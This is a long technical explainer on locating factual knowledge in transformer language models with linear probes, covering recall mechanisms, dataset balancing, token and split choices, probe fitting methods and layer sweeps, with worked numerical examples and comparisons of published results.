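# Locating Factual Knowledge in Language Models with Linear Probes, and How Training Moves It

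## What it means to say where a model keeps a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Models trained on large amounts of text learn many facts. For example, most of them rank "France" first when given "The city of Paris is in". Training stores these facts somewhere among the model's billions of numerical weights, and some researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out where.

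The linear probe, one of the field's most common tools, is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes internally, while the model stays fixed. If a probe separates true statements from false ones at layer 15 but fails at layer 2, something related to truth has become readable between those layers. Researchers use probes to find the layers and components where this happens, and to track how they change during training. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of the model's parts and some care about what "where" means.

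### One sentence through a transformer

The models in this literature are nearly all transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The city of Paris is in France." typically gives eight, counting the full stop. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The model then applies a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and each layer adds two further vectors at every position:

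x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward layer. The stream is a running sum, so x(15) is the starting vector plus everything the first fifteen layers added. An activation is any vector the model computes for a given input, layer, component and token. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction in the stream to a slider that heads and feed-forward layers move up or down.

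Attention heads copy information between positions. At "in", a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at "in". Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs or FFNs, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these into probabilities for the next token.

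Attention heads can only use the current token and earlier ones, so the activations at "Paris" are identical in "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". These activations may encode the fact that Paris is in France, but they cannot encode whether the sentence is true. Only activations from the country's name onwards can encode that.

### Storage, recall and the truth signal

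"Where does the model keep the fact that Paris is in France?" runs together three different questions.

One kind of claim is about which weights store the association. Weights are the same for every input, and researchers test a storage claim by changing or disabling some weights and checking whether the model loses the fact.

Another question is about recall, or where the association enters the activations during a particular run. The answer is a layer and a token, such as "layer 5, at Paris". Researchers usually test it by blocking or replacing activations and checking whether the model still predicts "France".

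Then there is the truth signal. Given many complete statements, some true and some false, at which layer and token do their activations separate?

A truth probe gives direct evidence only about the truth signal. If a probe scores well on the residual stream after layer 15, at the full stop, this shows only that the vectors there differ between true and false statements. Because the stream is a running sum, an earlier layer may have added the difference. The weights that link Paris to France may be in an even earlier layer, and they may have acted at another token.

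### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from two papers led by the computer scientist Mor Geva. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out that a feed-forward layer has the form of a lookup. Leaving out constant terms,

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

The layer compares the incoming vector x with many "keys" k. The function f sets negative matches to zero. Each matching key contributes its "value" v in proportion to the strength of the match, and the layer adds the total to the residual stream. Such layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

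To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training snippets that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the snippets often shared just their last word, while in the upper layers they shared a topic, such as television shows. This is better evidence for pattern detection than for stored facts. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that actually followed the key's best snippet in only about 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance but rare. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, so it is unlikely that a fact is stored in a cell of its own.

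The second paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), dealt with facts directly. Geva, Bastings and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts that each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see the effect. They describe three steps, illustrated below with the prompt "The city of Paris is in".

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the activation at the last token of the subject, "Paris", with many of its attributes. When the researchers cancelled early feed-forward layers in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words they could decode from this activation fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention cost less than 30%.
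2. Information about the relation ("is in") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers carry the matching attribute, "France", from the subject to that last token. For 68.2% of prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top-ranked word. For feed-forward layers the figure was 31.3%.

The paper also reports that in 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2, at least one head stored the link between subject and attribute in its own weights. Summaries tend to omit this result, but it means that even the standard account does not confine storage to feed-forward layers.

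Later work mostly supports the recall part of the account. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) locates recall in early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But the pattern varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran tests of this sort on 17 models. GPT and most Llama models fitted the account, but in Qwen models early attention seemed to contribute more than the feed-forward layers. Their own tests do not fully agree, however. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting out the attention layer with the most concentrated effect removed only about 8% of the measured effect on the answer, while cutting out the equivalent feed-forward layer removed 84%. Choe and colleagues attribute this to information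 bypassing a blocked head, and they rely on a stronger form of blocking. It seems safest to conclude that both components matter in Qwen.

The claim about storage is more doubtful. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject before the model can give the right answer, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Recall finished early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. It needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of facts the researchers could force the model to use a second, deeper set of layers instead. They acknowledge that the model may never use these backup routes normally, but they call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading".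 They also suggest that the need for several steps explains why, as Peter Hase and others found in 2023, the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing methods locate it.

A more radical alternative is that the facts are stored in the subject's own vector. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects. Each subject's vector came to hold a blend of all the subject's attributes, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one the prompt called for. When the researchers froze that layer and wrote new facts into the subject vectors, the layer retrieved many of the new facts without retraining, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. Their evidence for full-sized models is only correlational. In five such models, a linear map could read attributes from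 the last subject token, and it worked best roughly 50–80% of the way through the network.

That range seems to conflict with the result from Hochman and colleagues, since both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B. By one measure, the attribute is ready for the rest of the network to use around layer 5, and by the other, a linear map reads it best at about three-quarters of the model's depth. These results are compatible because the network can use an attribute well before a linear map reads it best. The peak of a readout curve is therefore a poor guide to when the information arrived.

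### From recall to a truth signal

For whole statements, the best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, whose data includes sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." They used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. In Llama-2-13B, three groups of activations affected whether the model labeled a statement true or false. The first was over the city's name, the second over the statement's last word and full stop, and the third at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the truth signal and trained their probes on it.

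*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) describes one way a one-layer toy model can turn a recalled fact into a signal about truth. At the stated attribute, the model adds a vector for the attribute it has recalled and subtracts a vector for the one it has just seen. The two largely cancel for "Paris is in France" but not for "Paris is in Japan", where the remainder makes the total vector longer. The rescaling step that transformers apply to their vectors then turns this difference in length into one that a linear classifier can detect. It is not settled whether large models do the same. If they do, the truth signal depends on recall, and a truth probe that fails after further training could mean either that the model has lost the fact or that the fact is intact and the comparison has changed.

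### The linear probe and its score

A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is an activation, θ is a list of weights with one entry per coordinate of x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit θ and b on labelled examples so that p comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The vector θ is the probe's truth direction.

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They found that probes do better at deeper layers, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They explained that the network rearranges information already present in the input into a form that a linear classifier can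 use. A successful truth probe should likewise be read as a sign that the distinction between true and false statements has become linearly separable by that layer.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A cut-off at 0.5 would classify only four of the six statements correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing layers whose scores sit at different levels. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, picks the layer for its truth classifier by the highest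 AUROC on held-out data.

Probing language models for truth became popular at the end of 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a linear probe without labels by requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier with labels and tested it on topics it had not seen in training. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe, though later papers often group it with them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted a separate linear probe to every attention head of LLaMA-7B and reported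 a 40% gap between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers. Some of that gap comes from the difference in tasks, since a classifier choosing between true and false is right half the time by guessing. Marks and Tegmark then narrowed the problem to simple, unambiguous statements and tested whether a probe trained on one kind would work on another. In large enough models it often did, and a direction found by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one generalised about as well as those from more elaborate methods.

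## Preparing the statements and fitting the probe

A linear probe will use any difference between its two groups of examples that a weighted sum can express. If the true statements in a dataset are shorter than the false ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. Most of the design work is therefore choosing the examples, labels, token and split before fitting the probe.

### Given statements or the model's own answers

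One option is to give the model complete statements, some true and some false, and record its activations as it processes them. The labels are certain, and the researcher controls the wording. Marks and Tegmark did this with facts their models had very likely learned, so that a probe would not fail merely because the model lacked them.

The alternative is to let the model answer questions, grade the answers, and train the probe to separate right from wrong ones. This is useful for building an error detector, which needs to catch the model's own errors. But grading introduces mistakes into the labels. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and graded them first by keyword overlap, then with two stronger language models as judges. The share of conclusions counted as correct fell from 15.7%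 to 5.5%, so most of the "correct" keyword labels were wrong. The errors were also systematic, because keyword overlap depends on wording. Any activation that encodes wording could therefore predict the labels, and the resulting probe still appeared to work on new problems.

The two designs may not find the same direction. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 817 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset. But the mean-difference direction from those supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had written itself, which is no better than guessing. The cosine between the directions from the two settings was −0.095, so they were nearly perpendicular. This is only one model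 and one dataset, but it is reason enough not to describe a probe fitted on given statements as a detector of the model's own errors.

Villuri and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the model judges a supplied conclusion by answering "yes" or "no". They made each false conclusion by changing one detail of a true one, so the labels are exact, and one-word answers can't differ in style. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, although half were false, while a probe on its activations scored 0.964.

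### Balancing the labels

Even a simple template needs care. For their city statements, Marks and Tegmark took cities with more than 500,000 people, then dropped city-states, cities that shared a name with another on the list, and cities outside a set of widely recognised countries. They wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city, drawing the country in the false statement with probability equal to its share of the true statements. China has many large cities, so if they had drawn countries evenly, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have learned to recognise China.

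If A and B were independent and each true half the time, "It is the case both that A and that B" would be true only a quarter of the time. Marks and Tegmark kept them independent but made each true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that the compound statement is true with probability (1/√2)² = 1/2. For "either A or B" they used 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which also makes the compound statement true half the time.

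Balancing the words doesn't remove the associations between them. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, and true city statements tend to pair closely associated names like these. "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs the same names but is false, so when the training data includes both versions of each statement, association no longer predicts truth. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both versions improved accuracy on other datasets, although most of the gain came from other statements containing "not".

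Some statements are neither true nor false, at least given the information available to the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing probes often confidently classify these as true or false. A probe with only two classes must assign them to one of the two, so a study that includes such statements should add a third class or a rule for abstaining.

### Choosing the token

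A model produces an activation at every token of a statement, but the probe is usually given only one. Most studies use the last token because attention lets it draw on everything before it, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false. The full stop avoids this because it is the same token in every statement.

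The full stop isn't always the right place to probe, though. In Llama-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that it carried information about the whole statement for cities but not for Spanish translations. *The Trilemma of Truth* objects more generally that probing the last token assumes a signal that arises mid-sentence will survive to the end. Probes fitted there also produce confident predictions at words like "the" and "of", before the sentence contains a claim. This matters little for the city template, where the country comes right before the full stop. In longer sentences, it is worth trying the token that completes the claim.

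The final punctuation mark in the prompt seems to matter little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that prompts ending in a colon and prompts ending in a full stop gave very similar truth directions, especially in later layers. The instructions in the prompt had a larger effect.

With the model's own answers there are more candidates. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which studies questions in mixed Hindi and English, uses two of them:

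- The last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A probe that works here predicts an error in advance, but it may only be detecting hard questions. In the experiments of Villuri and colleagues, four simple measures of difficulty beat every probe at this position.
- The last token of the answer. Here the probe can use the completed answer, including its length and style.

Another option is to probe the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Paris" in "I believe it's Paris, the capital." According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Hadas Orgad and colleagues showed that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in these tokens. But they are difficult to find automatically. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to locate them, with 96.6% accuracy, and discarded the examples where it failed after five attempts. Discarding those examples could bias a dataset towards clear,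 short answers.

Formatting can also make a good probe unreliable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes fitted on plain text to the same kind of statement inside a chat format. AUROC was 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen3 8B and 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but it fell to chance at layers 24–30 of the Llama model. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, warns that accidentally giving the model two start-of-text tokens instead of one can change a probe's results.

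### Splitting the data

Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the other 20%. Every city has one true and one false statement, so a test statement's partner has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. This overlap matters much less for their main results, which come from testing on different datasets, than it would for a study that reports only a random split.

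A probe can score much higher when the same people appear in both its training and test data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on activations to predict whether a model had answered questions about scientists correctly. Across three models, AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.77 when no scientist appeared in both sets, and between 0.86 and 0.90 when they split the data by question, which allowed the same scientist to appear in both. The two protocols differed in other ways too, but a second detector, which works mainly by deleting key words from the question, gained only 0.01–0.03 from the same change. Most of the rise is therefore probably leakage, with the network having learned which people the model tends to get wrong.

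Leakage can also lower a score. Yen's training data came in pairs, with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in one example but not in the other. With a random split, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because each test example had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe gave it the copy's label. Keeping both members of a pair in the same split raised accuracy to 0.56. True and false statements about the same city also form such pairs, so accuracy well below chance is a sign that they have been split between the training and test sets.

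City statements also name two entities, a city and a country, and strictly neither should appear in both the training and test sets. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) splits pairs of words by first dividing the vocabulary, then discarding any pair with one word on each side. It treats different forms of a word as one, so if "body" is in the training set, "bodies" cannot be in the test set. City statements can be split more simply by dividing the countries, placing each city with its own country, and drawing the false country from the same side.

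The error bars should use the same grouping. Villuri and colleagues built their 1,200 conclusions from 30 logical structures. They tested on one structure at a time after training on the other 29, and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole structures, because conclusions that share a structure aren't independent evidence.

### Three ways to fit the direction

The common linear probes differ in how they choose the direction θ.

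Logistic regression searches for the θ and b that minimise

L(θ, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖θ‖²

where p(x) = σ(θ · x + b) is the probe's output and yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty matters because an activation has thousands of coordinates and a dataset may have only a few thousand statements, so an unpenalised probe can fit accidents of the sample. Across three models and three datasets, Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.928 without the penalty and 0.952 with it. They used a much stronger penalty than the usual software default, with C = 0.001 instead of 1 (C is an inverse measure of λ).

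The mean-difference probe needs no search:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones.

Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, corrects this direction for the way activations vary within each class:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each the mean of its own class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. If both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier is more accurate than the one with this θ and b = −½ θ · (μ⁺ + μ⁻). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression would then find the same direction, given unlimited data.

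Σ is hard to estimate from limited data. With 3,072 coordinates, it has about 4.7 million separate entries. If the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that the variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from n examples with d coordinates will range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))² along the estimated matrix's principal directions. For d = 3,072 and n = 20,000, that is 0.37 to 1.94, and inverting the estimate exaggerates the underestimated directions most. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which rescales the coordinates to unit variance and replaces their correlation matrix R with (1 − α)R + αI, where α ranges from 0, which leaves R unchanged, to 1, which ignores all correlations.

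Penalised logistic regression is the safest default for classifying more examples of the same kind. LDA is a reasonable alternative if examples far outnumber coordinates or if it includes shrinkage. The plain mean difference is better suited to steering. It is also better suited to test data unlike the training data, because the Σ of one dataset may not describe another. Marks and Tegmark corrected the mean difference with Σ only when testing on the dataset they had trained on. Small samples also favour simple estimators. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a three-dimensional method built around the mean difference beat full logistic regression with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but lost to it with 500 or more.

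### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The mean activations for true and false statements differ by 2 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second, so μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (2, 0). Within each class, activations are normally distributed, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

The mean-difference probe uses only the first coordinate. The class means lie two standard deviations apart, and for normal distributions

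AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

For LDA,

Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = (1/0.36) × (2, −1.6)

which points along (1, −0.8). The corrected probe therefore scores x₁ − 0.8x₂. The means still differ by 2, but the variance of the score is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The separation rises to 2/0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations and AUROC to about 0.99.

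The second coordinate is useless by itself, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. It helps because it shares most of its random variation with the first, so subtracting it cancels noise. The corrected direction classifies best, even though it lies about 39° away from the direction in which true and false statements differ.

Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still detect the same feature. The direction that classifies best also may not be the best one for steering. In most of their tests, Marks and Tegmark changed a model's answers more by moving activations along the mean difference than along the logistic regression direction.

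A frozen probe's AUROC can also fall during training when only the noise around the truth direction changes. Suppose further training reduces the covariance in this example from 0.8 to 0 and leaves both means where they were. Truth keeps the same direction and strength, but the AUROC of the frozen corrected probe falls from 0.99 to about 0.87.

### Labels that remove cues in the answer

Balancing is harder for the model's own answers, because nobody controls how they are written. A probe trained to separate right from wrong answers may learn that short answers tend to be right. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, propose a labelling scheme to prevent this. They append the word "True" or "False" to each answer, read the activation at that word, and train the probe to predict whether the word fits:

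| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | fits |
| Correct | "False" | does not fit |
| Wrong | "True" | does not fit |
| Wrong | "False" | fits |

The four classes are equal in size, so an answer of any length or style is as likely to be paired with "fits" as with "does not fit". Neither the answer nor the appended word is informative on its own.

They tested three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 32 answers and graded each by whether it approximately matched the reference answer. They used separate groups of 20,000 questions for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, which gave between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples per model. They then applied the probes without retraining to HaluEval, another question set, and PopQA, which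 asks about little-known people and things.

The main probe was non-linear, a small neural network with three hidden layers. It was compared with linear probes trained on the same four classes, and with a network of the same design trained on binary labels, right or wrong, at the last token of the answer. LDA was the strongest linear probe on TriviaQA in all three models. The table gives AUROC, and every score was higher than all those obtained from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.

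| Model | Test set | Four-class, non-linear | Four-class, LDA | Binary, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
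| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On TriviaQA, binary labels did better for Gemma and Llama. On the new datasets, the four-class network did better in five of six cases. One would expect this pattern if binary probes rely partly on cues specific to TriviaQA. Bhandari and colleagues point out that the two setups also use different tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The token clearly matters, because when they applied the four-class network at the end of the answer, with no word appended, it reached 0.70 for Gemma and was indistinguishable from chance for the other two models.

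PopQA has its own labelling problem because its questions often involve ambiguous names. The models sometimes responded with a question about which person was meant, and the grading counted these responses as wrong. They made up 21.7% of Llama's answers and 15.6% of Qwen's, compared with at most 1.35% for any model on TriviaQA. Low scores on PopQA may partly reflect this kind of "wrong" answer, which was rare in the probes' training data.

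A more serious doubt about the scheme itself is that a cue in the answer can predict the label in combination with the appended word, even though neither the answer nor the word predicts it alone. Suppose that 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could then predict "fits" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and "does not fit" otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time using only the answer's length and the appended word. This rule is an exclusive-or (XOR), the standard example of a function that a small neural network can compute but a weighted sum cannot. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probes might be using such a rule.

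The linear results are more convincing because a linear probe cannot by itself combine length with the appended word, although the model's layers might already have done so. The LDA scores are lower, but they also beat the binary network's in five of the six transfer tests, mostly by small margins. The scheme therefore probably helps probes transfer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Is the signal linear?

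Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal. Their network beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, and beat every linear probe in five of the six transfer tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the plain mean difference scored highest, at 0.67.

Lee and colleagues had argued the opposite three months earlier. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on right and wrong responses supplied by three datasets. Projecting activations onto the difference between the means for right and wrong responses gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage and 0.952 for penalised logistic regression. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They concluded that the signal is overwhelmingly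 a single shift in the mean, and that more complex probes seem necessary mainly because covariance is hard to estimate.

The drop in AUROC to 0.499 after they remove the mean-difference direction is weaker evidence than it looks, though they treat it as showing that the direction is necessary. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved, in a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote, that when two classes have equal means, the best linear predictor does not depend on the input. Removing the mean difference makes the means equal, so a linear probe should fail afterwards whatever the data look like. In the two-dimensional example, removing it leaves only the second coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.5, even though that coordinate had raised the score from 0.92 to 0.99. The network's failure to improve on logistic regression is much better evidence that the boundary is linear.

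The word "single" also needs qualifying, because each dataset has its own shift. The mean-difference directions from the three datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the covariance explanation by fitting LDA on all their data instead of 20,000 examples. This raised AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, so poor estimation had been part of the problem. But it closed only 41% and 25% of the gap to the network, and shrinkage then added at most 0.01. They also restricted Gemma's activations to the directions that varied most. With 16 of the 2,304 directions, the network kept about three-quarters of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HaluEval. It lost all of it on PopQA, where it needed 256 directions, so a probe that needs few dimensions on familiar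 data can still need many on other data.

Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues also ran linear probes on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which scored between 0.92 and 0.96. On the same two models, the linear probes of Bhandari and colleagues reached 0.63 and 0.61. The tasks were different. Lee and colleagues used supplied responses and binary labels, while Bhandari and colleagues used the model's own answers and an exclusive-or that puts linear probes at a disadvantage by design.

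The simplest way to decide between these explanations would be to keep only the examples that end in "True". The probe would still read the same token, but the label would be whether the answer is correct, with no exclusive-or needed. If the network's advantage disappears, it came from the labelling scheme. If it persists, either correctness in the model's own answers has a non-linear component or the answers contain non-linear surface cues. To separate those two possibilities, one could select training answers so that length predicts correctness and test on answers where the relation is reversed. A probe that depends on length would then score below chance.

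The evidence for a linear boundary is strong for supplied responses but will remain unsettled for the model's own answers until someone runs these tests. A non-linear probe is still worth fitting as a check, though a higher score alone doesn't show that it has found more of the model's factual knowledge.

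## Sweeping the layers

A single probe shows whether true and false statements are separable at one layer. Researchers fit a probe at every layer and plot the scores against depth to find where the statements become separable. This layer sweep takes little compute because one run of the model produces the activations for all its layers.

1. Run each statement through the model and save the residual stream at the chosen token after every layer. Save the starting vector too, as layer 0.
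2. Split the statements into training, validation and test sets, and keep the same split at every layer.
3. Fit a probe at each layer on the training set.
4. Plot the validation AUROC against depth and choose a layer from this curve.
5. Report the test AUROC at the chosen layer. The test scores of other layers can appear in the plot, as long as they play no part in the choice.

Layer 0 is a useful check because the model has computed nothing there yet. If every statement ends in a full stop, the starting vectors at that token are identical, so AUROC must be 0.5. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an average layer-0 AUROC of 0.534 across six models when the probe reads the last word of statements without a full stop. The excess over 0.5 comes from the words themselves.

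Choosing the layer on validation data matters because the best of thirty noisy scores is usually too high. Vicidomini measured this effect on 45 pairs of true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the direction along which the members of each pair differed most. Vicidomini repeated the sweep 200 times, randomly swapping "true" and "false" within pairs each time. The best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one run out of twenty, so a score of 0.62 with the real labels would not have been evidence of a signal. The real labels gave 0.938, so the signal was genuine.

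The position of the peak is also uncertain. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, swept three models using 400 answers per dataset, 80 of them for testing. With that many test examples, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, which probably exceeds most differences between neighbouring layers. Resampling the statements and repeating the sweep gives a range of layers, which is better to report than a single peak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives such ranges for Qwen3-1.7B. For the correctness of answers about obscure subjects, the range covered nearly the whole network, so the paper makes no claim about depth from that peak.

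### Rules for choosing a layer

The most common rule is to choose the layer with the highest validation score. This works badly when many layers are equally good. On Aiersilan's simplest dataset, several late layers of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.000, and the selected layer was 32 for a linear probe and 28 for a small neural network. A stricter version scores each layer on kinds of statements that the probe was not trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this with statements about definitions, logic, fiction and other domains, and chose layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after testing every fifth layer.

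Another rule needs no probe. For each layer, it compares the distance between the two classes with the spread inside them:

R = (‖μ⁺ − μ‖² + ‖μ⁻ − μ‖²) / (Var⁺ + Var⁻)

Here μ is the mean of all activations, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means for true and false statements, and Var⁺ and Var⁻ are the variances within each class. All these quantities are averages over coordinates. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used the ratio to choose layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues) also got layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 33 for Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-2-7B the ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish translations, so it gave little guidance for the other topics.

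The variance ratio can miss the layer where a probe works best because it ignores correlations between coordinates. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, raising the covariance from 0 to 0.8 raises the best linear probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99 but leaves R at 0.5.

Marks and Tegmark instead used activation patching to choose which activations to probe, selecting those that changed the model's answer when replaced. These activations influence the output, but the classes may be easier to separate elsewhere.

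The table shows how much the choice of layer can vary for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The last three rows come from *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used the most predictive attention head at each layer and chose the layer with the best signal-to-noise ratio on the training data.

| Study | Rule | Data | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Variance ratio | Simple statements | 12 |
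| Aiersilan | Highest AUROC | TruthfulQA | 13 |
| | | HaluEval | 15 |
| | | FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17 |
| | | Template statements | 32 |
| Guo and colleagues | Signal-to-noise | HELM | 13 |
| | | TrueFalse | 21 |
| | | HaluEval2 | 28 |

Some of the variation is just a difference in numbering. Bao and colleagues count layers from 0, while Aiersilan reserves 0 for the starting vector, so Bao's layer 12 may be Aiersilan's layer 13. But even when the rule for choosing a layer stayed the same, changing the data moved the chosen layer by 15 layers or more. In Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues got a different layer from each of five splits of one dataset.

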